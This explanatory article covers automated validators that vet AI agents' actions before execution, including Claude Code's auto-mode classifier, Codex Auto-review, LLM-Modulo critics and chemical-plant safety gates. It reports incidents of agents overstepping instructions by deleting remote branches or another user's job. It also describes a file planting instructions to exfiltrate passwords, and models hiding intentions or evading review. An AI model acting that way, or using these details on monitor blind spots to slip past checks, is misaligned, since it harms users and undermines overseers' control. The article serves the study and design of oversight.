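# Verifying AI-generated proposals before execution: acceptance, rejection and validator design

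## How an AI's proposal is checked before it is carried out

In an AI system that uses verification before execution, the model that chooses an action cannot carry it out directly. The model writes a proposal, an automated check accepts or rejects it, and other software carries out whatever passes. The check usually replaces a person who would otherwise have to approve each step. The model is usually a large language model, a system such as Claude or GPT that generates text, including plans and computer commands. Coding assistants work this way because a wrong command can destroy files or publish private data. Researchers have also built such systems for planning problems and simulated chemical plants.

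### From request to verdict

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its "auto mode", an automated check replaces the programmer's approval of individual commands. Auto mode launched on March 24, 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans that August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

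Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control program Git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a search pattern for the old ones, and issues a command to delete them.

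The deletion command has not run yet. Claude Code first checks it against fixed rules. Tools that only read or search files run without further review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect later through version control. A command that deletes branches on a server is in neither group, so it goes to a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier blocks it. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

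If the classifier had allowed the command, Claude Code would have run it. Instead, the agent receives the denial as the command's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. The agent could, for instance, delete only local branches or ask the user which branches to remove. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the human for input. If no human is available, it ends the process.

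The user can also change the verdict. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user can clear some actions, including the deletion of remote branches, by naming both the destructive operation and its target. The request "Clean up old branches" names neither. According to the same documentation, the reason displayed for a block in most sessions is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores each action on a severity scale and writes no explanation.

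### Terms and error rates

The delete command is a **proposal**, a plan or action that a model has generated but the system has not yet carried out. The agent is the **proposer**. The **validator** is the automated check that decides whether a proposal may go ahead. Here, it consists of the fixed rules and the classifier. The **executor** carries out accepted proposals. The **specification** is the written rules, limits or goals that the validator checks a proposal against. A system also needs a **fallback** for when no proposal passes, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

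A **sound** proposal is one that the executor ought to carry out, judged by a standard independent of the validator. Without that independence, whatever the validator accepted would count as sound, so the validator could never be wrong. Older work on program verification could mostly set this problem aside. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that classical verification takes the specification as given and trusted, but that with systems built on language models, we must first ask whether the specification and the evaluator deserve that trust. For example, the proof checker Lean confirms every step of a formal proof, but it does not check whether a statement that a language model wrote is the right one to prove.

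Suppose a validator handles 1,000 proposals, and that someone later establishes which of them were sound. The counts below are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Unsound | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The **acceptance rate** is accepted proposals divided by proposals submitted, here 941 of 1,000, or 94.1%. The **base rate** is the share of unsound proposals among those submitted, here 5%. The **false acceptance rate** is the share of unsound proposals that the validator accepts, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The **false rejection rate** is the share of sound proposals that it rejects, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Both error rates are divided by row totals in the table. Dividing by column totals gives very different numbers, because only about 1% of the accepted proposals are unsound (10 of 941), while almost a third of the rejected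 ones are sound (19 of 59).

The acceptance rate, too, depends on which actions are counted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar review step in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Its acceptance rate is therefore 99.0% of the actions it reviewed, while 99.93% of all the actions went ahead.

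The research literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but sources differ on which error each term refers to. Anthropic counts a block as the positive result, so its false positive is a harmless action blocked (a false rejection) and its false negative is a dangerous action let through (a false acceptance). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) counts a verdict of "correct" as the positive result, so its false positive is a wrong answer accepted (a false acceptance). A low false positive rate therefore means few harmless actions blocked in Anthropic's usage, but few wrong answers accepted in the paper's.

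### Why the proposer does not approve its own work

Producing a good action and recognizing one are different problems. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) studies language models that propose operator actions after equipment faults in a simulated chemical plant. A model can diagnose the fault correctly and still recommend a step that hastens an automatic shutdown. A validator's acceptance conditions can also be so strict that it rejects a step that would have rescued production. Keeping the model and the validator separate lets an experimenter change the validator without changing the plant or the faults.

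OpenAI's main agent is optimized to finish the user's task, which, Trębacz and colleagues write, "creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome." The reviewer only decides whether one action should run. Anthropic goes further by removing the agent's own prose from what its classifier reads, so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the verdict.

Direct experimental evidence supports keeping the check in a separate context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions, and varied whether an action appeared in a fresh conversation, as material supplied by the user, or as something the model had just produced. The models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct. On software patches, where tests could show which ones worked, models rating in a fresh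 context scored a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the following turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code it had written after reading malicious instructions planted in the files. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. The bias depended on the action's position in the conversation, which a developer can change without buying a second model.

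Using a different model as the checker may still help. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct. In the invented table, the gain would be 98.9% minus 95%, or 3.9 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. One harmless reason may be that newer reasoning models often check their work while solving, which leaves less for a second pass to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 family's outputs.

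### LLM-Modulo: guessing and vetting

The best-known general statement of this design is the LLM-Modulo framework, which predates today's coding agents. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed it in *Position* (2024). In this framework, a language model guesses candidate plans, and external checkers, or critics, vet them.

The loop starts with a problem specification, which the user may fill out with the model's help. The model then produces a first plan. Critics often work on specialized formats, so a translator, which can be a language model, converts the plan into the form each one needs. Hard critics then test correctness, for example whether the timeline is consistent or the resources are sufficient. For plans written in a formal planning language, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks a plan against a model of the available actions, their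 preconditions and their effects. Soft critics assess style and the user's preferences, and the framework allows language models in this role.

If a plan passes all the hard critics, it goes to the user or the executor. If not, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt and the model generates another plan. The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, or a full list of errors. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built this loop for travel and scheduling tasks. Their system checks the format first, then the constraints, and allows at most ten rounds. In one example, the feedback on a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach was that the stay was too short for the chosen room's minimum-nights rule and that the breakfast on day three was invalid or missing from the data. People take no part in this inner loop, but experts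 help build the critics' model once for each domain, and users clarify each problem at the start.

If the critics are sound, the design never outputs a plan that violates their model, however poor the language model's guesses are. It doesn't guarantee a good plan, because the language model may never guess one. The critics also check plans only against their own model, so if that model is wrong, they can approve a flawed plan.

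Kambhampati and colleagues gave a stronger reason than bias or incentives for using external critics. They held that language models can neither plan nor verify plans, because what looks like reasoning in them is approximate retrieval. In their evidence, which came from the models of the time, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. On graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colorings it had already produced.

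The claim about planning no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced by a random string, a change that had severely hurt earlier models' performance. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that the smaller Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% success on PlanBench, a benchmark that the 2024 argument had relied on.

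Self-checking has also improved, though the results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticize and revise its own plans for stacking blocks, with no outside verifier. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five critiques, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect checker. On a harder set, accuracy reached 79.5% when the prompt supplied the rules and told the model to test each action's preconditions in turn, but only 57.5%, barely above the starting point, when the prompt simply asked it to evaluate the plan. These gains may be larger than the small ones in Lu and colleagues' study because block-stacking has explicit rules for every step and because, as Lu and colleagues also found, older models gain more from self-checking.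 The most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan.

The unqualified claim that models cannot check their own plans is out of date, but the architecture does not depend on that claim. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed, because even a model that outperforms the planning programs can produce an invalid plan.

### Permitted, workable, wanted

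A proposal can be "valid" in at least three senses: the rules permit it, it will work, or the user wanted it. A proposal can be valid in some of these senses and not others, as the branch deletion shows. The agent may well have had the access rights to delete the branches, and the command may well have removed exactly the branches that matched, but the user had perhaps never asked for that.

Claude Code has hard rules, which block an action whatever the user says, and soft rules, which an explicit request can override. The built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders is a hard rule. Under a soft rule, the agent may overwrite the shared history with a force-push if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". Neither kind of rule checks whether the command will achieve its purpose.

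In Vyas and Mercangöz's chemical plant study, the weakest configuration has only an **executability check**, which establishes that a command is well formed and within the interface's limits. A command can pass this check and still be a bad idea in the plant's current state. Another configuration applies fixed rules about evidence, the agent's authority and operating procedure, mainly to determine whether the action is permitted. A third runs the proposed action in a **digital twin**, a simulation of the plant, to predict its effects.

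LLM-Modulo's hard critics mostly check whether a plan will work, and its soft critics mostly check whether the user would like it. A validator built to answer one of these questions can make few errors by its own specification and still accept many proposals that fail on another. A 99% acceptance rate therefore means something different for a validator that tests syntax than for one that tests consent.

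Evidence on how well validators perform comes from several sources. Arithmetic determines what can be inferred about the proposer from an acceptance rate. Controlled experiments compare the same system with and without a validator. Tests on proposals with known answers measure how often a validator accepts bad proposals and how often it rejects good ones. Operating records show what validators accepted and rejected in use, and small trials add results from a few dozen cases or fewer.

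## How rules, simulations and proofs are used as validators

A validator can be ordinary software rather than a second language model. It can check a proposal's format, compare it with written rules, look it up in a map of the system's possible states, or simulate what would follow. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof that the proposal meets stated conditions. Simulations and proofs generally take more knowledge of the system and more work than format checks, but the simpler checks are still needed. For example, a simulation can predict that a command will lower the pressure in a tank, but a separate check is needed to establish whether the agent had permission to issue it.

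Several of these designs can be compared on the same commands in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant. A heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets, or setpoints. An independent safety system intervenes when a measurement reaches a protective limit, and at some limits it stops the plant. The language model can change setpoints or start a standby pump, but it cannot move the limits or override the safety system.

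### Checking the form of a command

The model submits a plan of up to three commands. A command can change a setpoint or the plant's feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or change nothing. The executability check compares the plan with a list of these commands and their permitted ranges. For instance, the column pressure setpoint must be between 0.90 and 1.12 bar, so a request for 1.30 bar fails. A request to start a pump that does not exist also fails.

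A developer needs only the interface definition to write this check. The check guarantees only that the executor can process the command, not that the command is appropriate for the plant's current state. In one run, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's target level. The new target was within range, but it drew liquid out faster from a drum that was already emptying. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with about 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

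### Rules on evidence, authority and procedure

The ADMIT framework (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) adds rules for when a command is acceptable. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework offline to evaluate language models' advice to plant operators. Vyas and Mercangöz place its gates between the model and the simulated plant, so that a command takes effect only if it passes them.

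Under ADMIT, the model must submit a structured record with each command. The record states the hazard it is addressing, the evidence it relies on, the checks it has made and its reasons. Suppose the model proposes to open the reactor's blowdown valve, which releases gas to reduce the pressure. The first four gates work as follows:

- T0, record integrity: The record must be complete, and its references must point to things that exist in the plant's documentation. In an offline test, attempts to bypass a protective function failed at this gate.
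- T1, evidence: The record must cite evidence of a pressure problem from a trusted ledger, which the software compiles from measurements, alarms and pump states. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
- T2, hazard: The record must identify the relevant hazard, such as excess pressure. Misra and colleagues recommend requiring only enough understanding to justify the action, because a sensible precaution may not depend on knowing the exact cause.
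- T3, authority and procedure: The agent must have the authority to open the valve in the plant's current operating mode, and it must have followed the prescribed steps. For a blowdown, the record also needs a recovery plan.

The requirements differ by command. Before changing a setpoint, the agent must confirm that the controller is running automatically and that its measurement is reliable. After a plant stop, the rules forbid setpoint changes.

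Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority for the model. At the lowest level, it may only advise. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At the highest level, it may propose actions within a predefined set and operating range. The model's authority can shrink during an incident, for example if the evidence becomes unreliable, but the model cannot extend it by arguing that a broader action is necessary.

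A proposal must pass every gate, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for missing authority. *ADMITBench* gives a failed record no overall score rather than a zero, which would still place it on the same scale as acceptable proposals. The framework also counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as legitimate actions, so a model with poor evidence has something admissible to propose.

These rules can catch a model that diagnoses a fault correctly but then exceeds its authority or skips a safety step. Because T0 to T3 do not predict physical effects, they can pass a well-documented command that makes matters worse. They can also reject a useful command because its record is faulty. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiments, ADMIT often rejected records because procedural steps were missing or out of order, or because the cited evidence was not in the ledger. In the later version of their protocol,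 the model could correct the record and resubmit the same command.

The gates guarantee only that a proposal complies with the written rules. They return the same verdict given the same record and software version, but the rules may still be wrong. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect safety constraints can produce misleading verdicts, and they call for engineers to review the rules for each plant. So far the framework has shipped with rules for two types of process, and both sets were written within the same project.

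### Maps of reachable states

To catch mistakes in the order of operations or the equipment involved, a validator can use a symbolic model, which represents a system as a set of possible states and the permitted moves between them. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes such a validator for recovery from plant faults. It checks whether the plant can reach the proposed next state, whether the named equipment exists, and whether the plan's valve and pump settings match that state.

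Suppose a mixing tank can drain through either of two valves, and one sticks shut. The fault removes draining through that valve from the map of possible moves, so a plan that relies on it fails, while a plan that uses the other valve passes. VAL, the plan checker in the LLM-Modulo framework, works similarly.

A symbolic check takes very little compute, so a system can let the model try many times. The check catches every violation that the map encodes. Building the map is much harder. Vyas and colleagues call collecting plant knowledge the dominant cost of deployment, because engineers must gather diagrams, safety logic, operating limits and fault lists, and then make them consistent.

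The map also omits quantities and speeds. If a reactor's cooling system is already running at full capacity, the map still allows a lower temperature target that the reactor cannot reach. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend a simulation for continuous adjustments. Many plants need both checks, because a fault may first require a change of operating mode and then new setpoints within that mode. The software must record which check failed, or the model may discard a good change of mode when only the new temperature target was wrong.

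### Projecting the consequences

A digital twin starts from a copy of the plant's current state, applies the proposed plan and calculates what happens next. T4, the last of ADMIT's hard gates, projects the next 30 minutes both with the plan and with no action. In Vyas and Mercangöz's version, T4 rejects the plan if the plan's projection crosses a protective limit or if its smallest safety margin is more than 0.2 below the smallest margin under no action.

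The margin puts different measurements on one scale:

margin = (limit − projected value) ÷ (limit − normal value)

The margin equals 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The formula works for both upper and lower limits because both differences change sign. At each moment, T4 takes the smallest margin among the monitored variables, then compares the lowest points the two projections reach.

The simulated plant's column normally runs at 1.0 bar, and the safety system stops the plant at 1.35 bar. The reactor normally runs at 335.74 K, and the safety system cuts its heating at 348 K. The projected peaks below are invented. The resulting margins are in brackets.

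| Projection | Peak column pressure | Peak reactor temperature | Smallest margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.14 bar (0.60) | 340 K (0.65) | 0.60 | Used for comparison |
| Plan A | 1.19 bar (0.46) | 340 K (0.65) | 0.46 | Accept: 0.14 lower |
| Plan B | 1.23 bar (0.34) | 340 K (0.65) | 0.34 | Reject: 0.26 lower |
| Plan C | 1.10 bar (0.71) | 344 K (0.33) | 0.33 | Reject: 0.27 lower |

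For Plan B, the pressure margin is (1.35 − 1.23) ÷ (1.35 − 1.0), or 0.34. T4 rejects the plan although the pressure never reaches its limit. Plan C improves the column pressure but heats the reactor too much, and the gain does not offset the loss. Plan A passes even though it is somewhat worse than doing nothing by this measure. That tolerance allows a recovery that temporarily reduces the margin. If column pressure sets the smallest margin in both projections, a drop of 0.2 corresponds to 0.07 bar.

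T4 only decides whether a plan is acceptable, whereas Vyas and Mercangöz's separate digital-twin validator looks for the best recovery among the model's proposals. It first looks for a plan that restores normal operation, meaning that the affected conditions return to acceptable values and stay there for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. If no plan achieves that, the validator ranks plans that avoid a stop first, followed by those that delay it longest. It breaks ties by fewest unresolved problems, then least time outside the acceptable operating region, and finally smallest remaining deviation from normal.

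One validator can therefore accept a plan that the other rejects, even when both use the same projection. Suppose the column will reach its pressure limit in 12 minutes if nobody acts, and the model's best plan delays this to 20 minutes. T4 rejects the plan because the projection still crosses the limit. If all of the model's attempts (at most four) fail this way, ADMIT sends no new command. The digital-twin validator can carry out the plan because the plan is better than doing nothing, and it then schedules another decision for 10 minutes later. In a real plant, the extra eight minutes might give an operator time to restore the cooling. However, the digital-twin validator does not check authority or procedure, so it can also carry out a plan that T3 would reject.

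Both validators depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz's twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden faults. A twin of a real plant would have to estimate the plant's state from sensors. In one of their fault scenarios, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. A twin that used that reading uncorrected would start with an error larger than the 1.0 bar between the normal pressure (3.0 bar) and the first protective limit (4.0 bar).

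A projection also misses anything that happens after it ends. If the reactor's hydrogen vent deteriorates and nobody acts, the plant stops about 168 minutes after the fault begins. A 30-minute projection made soon after the fault would not show the stop. Misra and colleagues require the plant's rules to set a minimum projection length, so that the advisory system cannot hide delayed effects by shortening the projection.

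Simulations are much slower than symbolic checks, so a system has time for fewer attempts, and useful feedback matters more. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit the plan would cross, by how much and on which equipment.

### Proofs attached to actions

A proof covers every case that its statement includes, whereas a simulation follows one course of events from one starting state. The forerunner of using proofs as validators is proof-carrying code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program must supply a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one, and the check does not depend on trust in the supplier.

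Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models' tendency to invent things does little harm when they write proofs, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies the idea to an agent's individual actions. The method comes from Hoare logic, a way of reasoning about programs by stating what must hold before and after each step. Each type of action has a precondition and a postcondition, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. For a file deletion, the precondition could require that the file is in a permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old, and that the agent has not reached its deletion limit. The postcondition could require that this file, and no other, was deleted.

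The agent proposes an action, and the software checks the precondition. If the precondition holds, the executor carries out the action and the software checks the postcondition. Only the precondition check can prevent a harmful step. A failed postcondition reveals the harm afterwards, when the software can still stop the steps that follow. These checks produce certificates that form a chain, in which each step must start from the state where the previous one ended. An agent therefore cannot get around a limit on deletions by treating each deletion as the first.

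Developers can write several other kinds of condition, such as spending caps, bans on particular tools or destinations, and rules against moving data out of its permitted area. Every condition must refer to something in the software's model of the system, so it is easy to write a condition about a file's age but hard to write one about whether the user will miss the file.

Proofs about larger pieces of software have long been too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models may bring the cost down. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to guide the project. Kleppmann expects that developers will be able to verify far more software if verification becomes much cheaper.

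Making proofs easier to produce would help less with certificates for single actions than with larger programs, because the conditions on an action such as a file deletion are not hard to verify. For larger programs, more of the remaining work would then be deciding what to prove.

### The gap between specification and intention

A proof establishes only its stated conclusion. For example, a proof may show that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof does not cover larger inputs or a multithreaded version of the program, and it does not show that the program's answers are correct.

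In Koomullil's test of action certificates, the rules for one task allowed five deletions, and the test inserted a sequence of six. The validator allowed the first five and blocked the sixth, as specified, but the test plan had labeled all six unsafe, so the first five counted as failures to block. Another unsafe action, moving a recently modified file, passed because the rule for moving files had no condition on age. Lean checked both cases correctly. Koomullil therefore claims only that the certificates verify stated computations, not that the result is right in the outside world.

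The gap can be harder to see when a language model also writes the specification. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which models propose specifications for existing code and a conventional bounded model checker checks the code against them. The checker searches for any violation within a set number of execution steps. One example is the function read_u32, which reads four bytes starting at a memory address the caller supplies.

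The model first proposes that the function is safe as long as the address is not empty. The checker finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it. No code inside the program calls the function that way, so the system does not report a bug. It tightens the condition to require four readable bytes, and the checker proves the function safe under that condition. But code outside the program can also call the function and may not meet the condition. Whether this is a security flaw depends on what the developers intended outside callers to do, which the proof cannot determine.

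A specification can also be too weak to test anything. Sun and colleagues' system therefore treats a successful check as inconclusive if the checker had no conditions to examine.

Rules and simulations have the same weakness. Someone chose T4's threshold of 0.2, and the plant's owner might still refuse a plan that meets it.

### When the world changes after the check

Even a correct verdict applies only to the state that the validator examined. An agent might get approval to delete an old file, and another program might save new work under the same name before the deletion runs. Computer security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

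Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant's clock while the model and validator worked, but the delays would matter in a real plant. With the locally run model Qwen3 8B, a decision using all the gates from T0 to T4 took 398 seconds on average. If the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails and nobody acts, the simulated plant stops after 414 seconds (6.9 minutes). Detecting the fault uses up some of that time, so the approved command could arrive after the plant had stopped.

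For slow actions, such as a gradual temperature change, Vyas and colleagues recommend continued monitoring after approval. The system compares the plant's behavior with the prediction and reacts if they diverge. Monitoring also catches equipment that does not respond, such as a valve that stays shut after the executor commands it to open.

Business workflows have the same problem on a longer timescale. In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng (2026) give the example of a language model that reschedules a family's Thanksgiving drives after the father's flight is delayed. The new schedule is well formed, but it reuses a travel time that was right for 3 p.m. and is impossible in the later rush hour. It also silently drops the plan to pick up Grandma.

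The Mnemosyne system treats each step that a model generates as a proposal to change a shared record. The proposal must list the earlier steps it depends on and the facts it assumes. Suppose the model proposes a hotel booking that depends on a confirmed flight. The validator looks up the flight in the current record. If the flight is still confirmed and nothing conflicts with the booking, the proposal can proceed. If the flight has been cancelled, the validator rejects the booking and records the reason, even though the proposal is correctly written and may have been sensible when the model wrote it.

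The flight's status could change between the lookup and the recording of the booking. Mnemosyne narrows this gap by repeating part of the check when it commits the booking. In a single database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, the software locks the records it is about to change and compares their version numbers with the expected ones to detect any intervening change. It then confirms again that every step the proposal depends on is still in force before writing the new step. Each proposal also carries a unique key, so if a crash causes the software to submit the same booking twice, the second attempt returns the existing record.

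The software can derive many of these checks from information it already keeps, such as the table of permitted state changes and the list of dependencies, so developers do not need to write new code for each task. They still have to write rules specific to the business, such as a capacity limit. In a test on a local database, validation reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%.

Mnemosyne can only check the dependencies and assumptions that a proposal declares or that its rules require, and it checks them against its own record. If an airline has cancelled a flight but the notice has not arrived, the record still lists the flight as confirmed and the booking passes.

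Mnemosyne calls the hotel's own reservation system only after committing the intention to book and placing the call in a queue, because a database transaction cannot undo a request that has already reached another company. If the flight were cancelled while the call was waiting, the system would need a further proposal to cancel the booking, and that proposal would have to pass the same checks. Chang and Geng specify how the system should handle outside calls that fail or are acknowledged late, but their experiments do not test those cases.

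## How language models are used as validators

Fixed rules and simulations need inputs that software can look up, such as a file's age or a valve's position, but whether a user authorized an action is rarely recorded in that form. Anthropic's incident log describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. A rule against deleting jobs would have prevented the mistake but also blocked the deletion the user wanted.

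Developers often use a **model judge**, a language model that acts as the validator. Anthropic instructs its judge to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. A model judge can also evaluate what a command does, not just its wording. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the judge evaluates the script, whereas a list of forbidden commands might be checked only against the harmless-looking line that runs it.

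### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

Auto mode now covers more users than it did in August. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic has made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, unless the user or organization has set a different one. Scripted runs start in manual mode.

Calling the classifier adds delay, so Claude Code decides on many actions without it. It first applies the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule asks the user to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run. Claude Code then exempts read-only actions and project edits from the classifier. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands (text commands to the operating system) and network requests.

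Allow rules are shortcuts that can let harmful commands through. Many programmers have allow rules for any command that begins with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for running a project's tests. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that its author did not foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

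An edit inside the project can do harm when someone runs the changed file. For example, a new line in an automated build script could send a password to an outside server. The agent can usually write that line without review, but the classifier examines the change when the agent tries to commit or push it.

### A cautious filter and a second look

At launch, Anthropic ran the classifier in two stages. In the first, the model read the session and output a single token meaning block or allow, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it allowed the action, the action ran. If it blocked the action, the model received the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asked it to reason carefully before deciding, and this second verdict determined whether the action ran. Because the two prompts were almost identical, the second stage could reuse most of the computation from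 the first, and the added computation was mainly for the reasoning.

In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed, and it sometimes clears one that the first stage caught. It therefore reduces false rejections but can only increase false acceptances, which is why Anthropic made the first stage so cautious.

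The launch version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. The staging may also have changed, since the classifier no longer writes an explanation in most sessions.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and which network connections it can make. It acts without review inside the sandbox but must request approval to go beyond it, for example to download a package or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. When Auto-review is on, a separate agent decides whether to approve these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature does not loosen the sandbox's restrictions.

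The sandbox's limits do not depend on a model's judgment, so a mistaken verdict affects only the request under review. But the reviewer reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot block harmful actions inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm within the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. They do not present Auto-review as protection against such a model.

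Users can choose auto-review with, for example, the command-line option "--approve-for-me", which appeared in version 0.147.0 according to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026). In April, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer's model as GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had replaced the general name "gpt-5.4" in the reviewer's code with the dedicated name "codex-auto-review", according to *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026). The new name lets OpenAI change the reviewer's model separately from the agent's.

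### What the judge should read

Claude Code sends its classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (requests to run a command or use other software) and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. It leaves out simple look-ups, the agent's prose and the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages.

Leaving out results protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent follows it. The classifier never reads the file, so the instruction cannot affect its decision. The upload would send passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it. The agent still reads the file, so a separate probe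 scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

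The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the name may have come from a list of the user's jobs, or the agent may have invented it. The same problem arises when a deletion command gives its target as a variable. If the classifier does not have the variable's value, it cannot determine which folder the command would delete, so a default rule blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

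Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from software checks, so it does not have to rely on the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, Claude Code checks whether any such work exists and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic also added a check on whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

Relying on the user's messages also causes problems. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction replaces the user's message, so the whole task looks authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts and the work when that agent finishes. In long sessions, the software condenses earlier conversation to save space, and a user's early instruction, such as "don't push", may be lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold for the whole session.

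OpenAI's reviewer receives more information, which according to OpenAI typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. The reviewer could use this material to find out where "job abc123" came from, but some of the text it reads may have been written by an attacker or the agent.

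More context helps with some kinds of review. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model reviewing code changes caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code, since whether a change works depends on the code around it. A model judging whether a user consented gains less from extra material, because consent depends mainly on what the user wrote, and the added material increases the risk of manipulation. Giving the judge facts that the software verifies itself, such as the state of a repository, avoids much of that risk.

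### After a denial

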